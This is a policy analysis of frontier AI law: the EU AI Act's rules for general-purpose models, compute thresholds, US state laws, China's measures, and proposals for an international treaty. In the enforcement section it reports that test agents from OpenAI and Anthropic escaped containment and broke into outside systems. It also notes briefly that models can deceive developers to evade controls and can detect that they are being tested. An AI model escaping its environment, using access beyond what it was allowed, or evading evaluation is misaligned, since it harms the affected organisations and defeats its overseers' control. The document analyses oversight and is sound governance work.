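Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its developer typically trains it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means it learns from data that people haven't labelled, for example by predicting the next word. Other companies can build the model into their own products. The developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In practice, these basic duties start at about 10^23 operations of training compute, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws.

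Article 51 creates a more strictly regulated class of general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses compute as a proxy for capability, and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, a company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

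For a model in this class, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess their strongest models for four risks: CBRN uplift, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. The deadline for reporting an incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for damage to someone's health or property.

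The Code requires outside evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it can't find qualified experts. CSIS reports that companies thought even this requirement went beyond the Act. Bengio, who led the Code's work on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have now joined. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

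Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance either. Schwab and colleagues point out that a company may use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only an official technical standard would create a legal presumption that it complies. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The Code, which contains the EU's most detailed rules on loss of control, is voluntary.

### Enforcement since August 2026

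Developers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce their duties for another year. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrective measures and impose fines, as 高 explains in the Chinese business newspaper article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million.

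The Commission's AI Office does this work. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

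The first hard case came from test incidents that summer. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had entered the systems of three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed, without naming the companies, that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use.

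Requests for information are the mildest of the office's powers. In September, a Commission spokesman had told reporters that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Even a request goes further than any international AI instrument, since it lets a regulator ask for what a company chose not to publish. But this one came after the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, 高 reports.

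The office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not count the same jobs, but the difference is large.

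In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) describes how companies still largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these as decisions. More staff at the EU AI Office wouldn't solve this problem. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. This would help outsiders compare companies, but a company could still openly set a low standard.

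The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, mostly left this part of the Act alone, and the rules for models took effect on time. However, it delayed many of the rules that depend on how AI is used. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images from 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

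Two smaller changes do affect general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues report that the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity", which could have extended the code to companies that hadn't signed it. Some providers must now report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of to national authorities.

### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's main weakness for frontier AI is its coverage of models not yet on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development more generally. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption puts the companies' tests outside the Act's scope. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the EU maintains its rules are sufficient, but that other legal experts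 have also questioned how far its powers extend.

The exemption is narrower than it first appears. A developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life cycle starts with its main pre-training run. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe therefore can't wait until launch to assess the model's risks. These rules work much less well for a research model that the company never intends to sell.

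Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that even such a model may fall under the Act. Recital 97 lends this some support. Under that recital, a company's own model is not on the market if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that a model might count as on the market if its work is essential to a product. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in France could plausibly meet that test, but one that only runs experiments to help develop its successor probably wouldn't.

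The question matters in practice because, as Andrš notes, OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face break-in says that a research model OpenAI used only internally played the largest confirmed role.

A regulator might also point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data, and the developers had meant to keep their agents contained. A court would have to decide whether the developers' plan or the agents' actual surroundings mattered more.

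The Commission has a much easier case if the company sells the model that misbehaved, because the duties in Article 55 already apply to that model. A company with a more capable model that it has not released is in a stronger legal position, even though that model may be more dangerous. The Act separately exempts exclusively military systems.

### How the compute threshold works

A company can estimate training compute before it starts training, and it doesn't need to know who will use the model. For an ordinary language model the usual approximation is

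C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. Then

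C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 but fall below California's 10^26. Its developer would have to evaluate the model and report serious incidents in the EU, while in California it wouldn't count as a frontier model. The example is realistic, since Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters.

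As of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) were above 10^26 and around fifteen were between the two thresholds, according to CSIS. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so some models have no estimate and the true counts are probably higher.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same level of ability. A model that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train this year could be matched with 1.2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after, which is below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was generally the stronger model.

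Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, has a similar effect. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap but strong distilled model in January 2025, New York's legislators tried to cover distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train, but they later dropped the clause. CSIS points out that developers could avoid such a rule by using another technique to produce small, powerful models.

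The thresholds also miss some of the compute used after the main training run. Both the EU and California count fine-tuning towards the total, but neither counts the compute a model uses while it works on an answer, although this can make the model more capable. If a customer lets a model write a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand, the compute used for that answer grows at least a thousandfold, but the training total doesn't change. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, define frontier AI by capability instead and set no numerical threshold.

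That definition suits a scientific report better than a law, because a company needs to know before training whether it must prepare a safety plan. The EU's mixture is a sensible compromise. The threshold identifies most of the models that need attention, and the Commission can designate smaller ones. California considered but abandoned a weaker version, in which the attorney general would have asked the legislature to act on smaller developers. The drawback of designation is that officials must first discover that a small model is dangerous.

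### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues made the most detailed study of national rules on general-purpose AI, covering the EU and nineteen countries and territories. Four are in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland), four in the Americas (Canada, Brazil, Peru and Chile) and three in Africa (South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya). The others are Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. None of these jurisdictions hosts a frontier developer, so each has to govern models that companies elsewhere have trained.

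Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for provisions in four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and the means of detecting breaches, and serious incident reporting. They used an AI model to find and classify many provisions, then checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The researchers recorded a missing rule as a finding only after a complete search. The final count was 101 instruments, 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

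Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. Most binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. A court order or an online safety law can still apply to AI-generated content without such a definition, but without one, a developer can't tell whether a rule applies to its model or only to a customer's product.

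The study sorts definitions by how they bring a model or system within a rule:

| Type | What brings it within the rule | Where the study found it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition-based | It fits a written description | Most jurisdictions with a definition |
| Capability-based | It crosses a measured line, such as training compute | EU, South Korea |
| Use-context-based | Somebody deploys it in a particular setting | South Korea |
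| Designation-based | A public authority names it | EU, South Korea |
| Output-modality-based | It produces a certain kind of content, such as text or images | Singapore and several others |

Some rules combine these criteria. South Korea's decree, for example, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. In the EU, crossing the compute threshold alone creates the presumption. A rule based on output can have odd results, since it covers a small image generator but not a highly general model that produces no content.

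The prohibitions also focus on uses, with 90 targeting a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. None takes effect at a set capability threshold, and 56% don't specify how to detect a breach. Several texts try to prevent loss of control, but in different ways. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for a real-time kill switch and limits on self-replication, India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's Code specifies when a developer should not proceed.

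Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on AI evaluation, but only six are in binding law, and companies usually test their own systems. Only two provisions in the sample call for tests of human uplift. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results.

The paper's main conclusion is that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. This is slightly too strong, because the paper's detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law among the binding provisions that apply to model developers. South Korea is therefore at least a possible exception, and its law also requires developers to assess and manage risk.

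Schwab and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. They chose the sample deliberately, so its percentages don't represent the world as a whole. They studied what the texts require and could rarely tell what happens in practice. For instance, a Japanese expert told them that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". They also based their categories partly on the EU's own law, so their finding that the EU has broad coverage is somewhat circular.

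The study leaves out defence and national security because governments often keep rules in these areas secret, and a researcher can't distinguish an unpublished rule from a missing one. The results describe only civilian governance. South Korea's law and the EU's both have exemptions for defence.

### The United States

The United States has no federal statute that requires frontier developers to test their models, so states have acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model.

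SB 53 is clearer than EU law about internal deployment. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its own models, and the company must send summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The international AI instruments impose no binding duty of this kind.

The law is narrow in other ways. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury, so the break-ins of summer 2026 would probably not qualify under that rule. A separate provision covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing.

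New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, ended up with the same thresholds. It requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual fifteen days. According to CSIS, both bills became weaker as they advanced. Earlier versions required outside evaluation, but the final versions only require developers to disclose whether they used it. A bill that Illinois approved in 2026 does require outside evaluation. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included a provision for fully shutting down a dangerous model. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has revived that provision.

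President Trump ordered a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. Federal officials test some models before release under voluntary agreements, and Executive Order 14409 keeps that access voluntary. However, CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The government can therefore restrict a frontier model when it wants to, but it has no rule specifying in advance which tests companies must pass.

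Three proposals in Congress would supply parts of such a rule, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As of 4 December, none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Beyond that they differ:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
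- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Schiff's bill comes closest to how medicines are regulated, but approval at release would come too late to prevent harm during internal use. Evaluators inside the company could catch such harm earlier. But most of the draft's measures would not start for eighteen months, which is a long time at the current pace of progress.

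### China

China's best-known binding rules on these models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators therefore see many models before the public does, which neither California nor New York guarantees.

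But the assessments look mainly at content. The measures require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid text that threatens state power, incites violence or discriminates. A model could meet these requirements and still be excellent at finding software flaws. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so they don't cover an unreleased research model or a service sold only abroad.

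Chinese technical bodies address frontier risk more seriously than the binding text does. The national AI safety framework they updated in September 2025 discusses loss of control and misuse for CBRN weapons, but it is non-binding guidance. Qiao and colleagues, most of them at Chinese institutions, want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. They rated 24 countries' readiness and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

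| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | 10^25 operations, or designation | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same as California | Service to the mainland public |
| Unreleased models | Disputed | Must assess internal use | Covers developers, with duties close to California's | Exempt without a public service |
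| Outside evaluation | Optional in the Act; expected under the Code, with exceptions | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used | Security assessment for influential services |
| Usual reporting time | "Without undue delay"; 2–15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | No set period for frontier incidents |

### Whether EU rules become the global baseline

The weakness of other laws would matter less if the EU's rules shaped how companies built every model. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the EU's influence on business practices worldwide the "Brussels effect". For example, after the EU's data protection law took effect, many firms rebuilt their systems once to meet it and saw no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere.

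Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI companies will apply EU rules worldwide. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that they will, at least if they signed the Code of Practice, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and building a separate model for each market would cost too much. Christoph replied in 2026 that AI compliance is easier to divide by market. A company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk documents, since training a model is more expensive than documenting it. But Christoph made an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may mean changing the model.

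Each of the two positions fits different duties. If a developer filters dangerous biology out of its training data to satisfy the Code, a customer in Brazil gets the same safer model. Protection of the model's weights also has to extend beyond Europe, because a thief can steal them from any data centre that stores them. But a developer can easily confine incident reports, access for evaluators and explanations of risk to Europe, along with some safeguards that work outside the model, such as a filter on what users may ask.

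A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld its multimodal Llama models, citing regulatory uncertainty. Each such decision weakens the EU's influence over that model, though few frontier developers would give up the whole market.

It is hard to prove that the EU caused the existing similarities. CSIS finds safety frameworks, risk assessment, risk mitigation and public disclosure in all nine of the laws, bills and voluntary texts it compared, but attributes this mainly to shared development. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a compute threshold before the EU had settled its own, and many of the same experts and companies then worked on both the Code and the state bills. Companies had also adopted several of these practices before any law required them, so a global baseline might just be what the industry already found acceptable.

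Countries outside the EU would get only part of the Act's benefit. Swiss authorities have written very little on general-purpose AI, and an expert who reviewed the findings of Schwab and colleagues attributes this to reliance on the Act's reach beyond the EU. A Swiss hospital may well receive a safer model because the developer complied with the Act. But if that model fails, Swiss officials can't use the Act to demand the developer's test results or order the developer to fix the fault. They would have to ask the company or the EU's AI Office for help.

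## What would an agreement need in order to cover these systems?

An agreement would need to require governments to regulate frontier developers before training starts, cover models that companies keep for their own use, and let other countries check that the rules are being followed. It would also need a rule for armed forces, which can train the same models on the same chips.

Researchers have worked out much of the design of such an agreement, and four proposals are detailed enough to compare. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which a developer may continue only while public evaluators accept the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles that would ban the training of larger models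 altogether. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes such a limit and examines how governments should relax or leave it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national rules and adds international institutions modelled on those for nuclear energy.

### Which systems to cover

A drafter can define the covered systems by training compute, by test performance, or by letting an authority name them. Only compute gives a government a number it can use before training begins.

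Even if governments agree to use compute, they still have to decide where to set the threshold. In their review of earlier treaty proposals, Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26. Belfield puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so each of those treaty proposals would have covered it, but the executive order would not. Because training keeps getting more efficient, one proposal in the review has governments meet every year to revise the threshold. Two specialists in compute policy suggest revising it every couple of months, but most treaty bodies take longer than that to reach agreement.

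Tested capability is closer to what people fear. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, developers already name some dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Finke adds that no one has defined capability levels that would withstand companies' attempts to get round them. A combined score such as Epoch AI's index, which draws on many benchmarks, is harder to manipulate than a single test, but a model that is mediocre at most things and excellent at virology could still get an average that looks harmless.

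Designating individual models, as in the EU, can catch small but dangerous ones, but an international authority would answer to governments that may want to protect their own companies. Scher and colleagues offer a partial solution for changes to their thresholds. The head of the agreement's technical body could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The same rule would work for designating models.

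The best scope clause would probably add tests to the EU's combination of a compute threshold and designation. The compute threshold would determine which developers have to notify a government, test results would determine what they may do next, and designation would cover dangerous models below the threshold, including specialised biological tools.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

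In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with a different shared measure, perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a test text has n tokens, and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position i. The model's loss is

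L = −(1/n) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_n)

and its perplexity is e^L. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that developers promise not to go below.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which each developer would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would need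 safeguards in place before each step up. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

A limit on perplexity would have an advantage over a limit on compute because it would account for more efficient training methods, which make a model better at predicting text without using more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR commentator who made this point but wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

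Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and because the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model learns to write code or solve scientific problems by trying things and receiving rewards. Loss measures the model before that stage, so a company at the limit could stop improving its pre-training, put its computing power into reinforcement learning and build a much more capable model without breaking its promise.

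A company near the limit would also have a reason to game the measure by making its model look worse. For example, it could leave out training data that resembled the test text. Inspectors would have to keep that text secret. They would also have to measure loss per character, because models divide text into tokens differently.

Kaplan's criticism is persuasive against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too. The two companies disagree more about which measurement to rely on than about whether to have limits. For a treaty, what inspectors can access matters more than this disagreement. They can estimate compute from chips and electricity, but they need the unreleased model to measure loss. Compute is therefore the better trigger for an inspection, and inspectors could then record loss along with other measurements.

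Both companies' plans are still voluntary. In September, Pachocki wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety commitments as mandatory standards, Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

### From what moment

Belfield proposes that companies notify their government before a frontier training run and later submit a risk assessment, which a regulator might have to approve. Scholefield and colleagues propose tests during development, at intervals that public evaluators choose. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require anyone planning a medium-sized run to first submit all the training code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. Either country could therefore stop a university in Brazil from training a modest model, and Brazil might reasonably object to that.

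Internal deployment is harder to cover because training has finished and no sale has taken place. The draft ban mostly doesn't restrict it. Scher and colleagues thought the models that existed in August 2025 weren't obviously capable of doing much to advance superintelligence themselves. They also thought controls on running models would be more invasive than controls on training them.

That judgement now looks mistaken. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the increase is hard to dispute. An agreement drafted now should require developers to test a frontier model before their own engineers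 use it for AI research, and to report that use to a national evaluator. California's rules on internal use provide a starting point.

### Who bears the duty, and what it requires

An AI treaty could reach companies through national law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does in the United States under a 1998 act. The treaty would have to specify what each member's law must contain, which the Council of Europe's phrase "other appropriate measures" does not do.

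A treaty should cover cloud providers as well as developers. Scholefield and colleagues would require cloud providers to identify their customers, as banks must, and to report how much compute those customers use. The duties also have to apply across borders. A company in one country may employ an engineer in a second who operates chips in a third, and Scher and colleagues would hold each country responsible for the part of the work done on its territory.

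The conditional treaty requires audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. Security needs attention. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level likely to stop criminal gangs. For the management audit, inspectors could interview staff about how the company handles risk, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants.

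The treaty also needs a rule for inconclusive evidence, which will be common. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues write that evaluators "should be convinced" that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they also say that governments should pause development if evaluators determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the evaluators. If the tests are inconclusive, a developer would have to stop under the first standard but could continue under the second. Drafters have to choose between them, and the choice could matter more than the compute threshold.

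Scher and colleagues would avoid the problem by banning all training above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Developers could keep running existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. The proposal would also ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

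### Military programmes

The conditional treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models. The draft ban covers both but allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, relying more on automatic monitoring and giving foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might consider this unfair. Existing treaties suggest three ways to handle the problem.

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds armed forces without a defence exemption. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, even at a military base, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. Under rules called managed access, the inspected country may protect its secrets by removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and limiting inspectors to a random selection of rooms, but it must make every reasonable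 effort to answer the suspicion in some other way.

Under an AI agreement of this kind, an army would have to obey the same training limit as a company. Inspectors could count the chips in a military data centre and measure the power they used while staff kept intelligence files out of sight. But to find out whether the chips were training a forbidden model, inspectors might have to examine the computation itself, which could be what the army needs to keep secret. Chemical weapons inspectors can avoid this problem because a sample can reveal a nerve agent without revealing a war plan. There is little experience to draw on, because by 2025 no country had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

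The draft ban borrows challenge inspections from this convention but weakens them. The ban's council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites.

Nuclear safeguards are more permissive. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA account for their nuclear material. But they may withdraw material from inspection for a military use that the treaty permits, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. They must tell the agency how much they are taking and in what circumstances, promise not to use the material in weapons, and return it to inspection when the military use ends.

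A government could similarly withdraw 20,000 chips from monitoring so that its navy could run an existing model. The ban on training a larger model would still apply, but nobody could check compliance while the chips were withdrawn. This is riskier with chips than with uranium, because inspectors can measure returned uranium and notice that some is missing, whereas chips used to train a forbidden model would come back unchanged and the navy would still have the model's weights.

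Human rights treaties let governments restrict many rights when security requires it, but they make some duties absolute. No government may suspend the ban on torture, even in wartime. An AI agreement could similarly let a defence ministry delay an incident report if the ministry could show a need for secrecy, but never let it skip testing or remove the means of shutting a model down. This would work only if reviewers could see secret evidence before an accident, but human rights courts usually get involved after the harm has happened.

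The chemical model fits a limit on training best because it exempts no military systems. If an agreement only required testing, governments might accept the human rights approach more readily, with evaluators from their own country doing the secret work.

### What inspectors can check

Chips are the easiest place to start. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce those processors. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre. Scher and colleagues note that China is building its own supply chain, so tracking chips would become harder over time.

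The largest data centres are also difficult to hide. A site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, can be detected from its size and electricity use. Intelligence agencies can probably find sites a tenth as large. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether 1,000 chips could be found, and expect that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

They would nevertheless require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The reason is how long an illegal training run would take on a cluster of that size. At low precision an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and a developer might realistically get half of that, so 16 of them manage

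16 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At this speed the cluster takes about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24, a delay few people would accept.

The calculation also explains the ban on research. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a model that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, and the same 16 chips could train it in nine days. Unless research slows, monitoring would eventually have to extend to ordinary computers.

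The operator of a declared training run would state what its chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun parts of the work to see whether they got the same result. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow connections would make it hard to train a new model while still letting customers use existing ones. Monitoring features built into the chips could later replace some inspectors, though Scher and colleagues think secure versions are probably two to five years away.

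Much remains hard to check. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is running a finished model without knowing whether the model is serving customers or being used to design its successor. A small group could find a more efficient training method using ordinary hardware. Evaluators can test a declared model but not one they don't know exists, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

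People may be the best source of information on these matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for whistleblowers to matter. They propose offering whistleblowers protection and asylum. Their plans to interview researchers and monitor where they work are more troubling, because governments could easily misuse these powers.

### How a party may leave

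Arms control treaties usually let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The conditional treaty doesn't mention withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members of such a treaty generally can't withdraw on their own unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that they can.

Finke recommends a notice period of four months. The worst case in this analysis is that a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so members would need to be free to respond within that time. Four months is fairly short, since about 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

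Scher and colleagues are more worried about a member leaving to race ahead. They require twelve months' notice, during which the country must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. A government might hesitate to join an agreement that it could leave only by dismantling its AI industry, but a short notice period would give everyone else little time to react. The longer period would be safer if the agreement included every country with many chips, in which case Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

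The agreement also needs a way to loosen its limits once developers have made AI safe enough. Finke rates several possible conditions for loosening them. A fixed end date is easy to verify but a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research is a much better guide, but governments would argue about whether it had happened. Finke therefore suggests a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. If the parties couldn't accept them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

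### The four proposals compared

| Choice | Conditional treaty | Draft ban on superintelligence | Limits with an exit | Four institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models above a compute threshold that evaluators set | Training above 10^22 operations | Training above a compute limit | Frontier training runs, with 10^26 operations as the current standard |
| Starting point | During development | Before training | Before training | Before training |
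| Who acts | States, with public evaluators | States, led by the US and China | NATO members and China | Companies at first, under national law |
| Main rule | Pause if the risk is unacceptable | No training above 10^24 operations | A limit that rises when conditions are met | Risk assessment, security, then approval for release |
| Military models | Ideally covered | Covered, with lighter checks | No separate rule | National rules address companies |
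| Checking | Audits, customs data, remote sensing, inspections | Chip tracking, on-site monitoring, whistleblowers | Relies on other proposals | Data-centre reports and audits, then an international agency |
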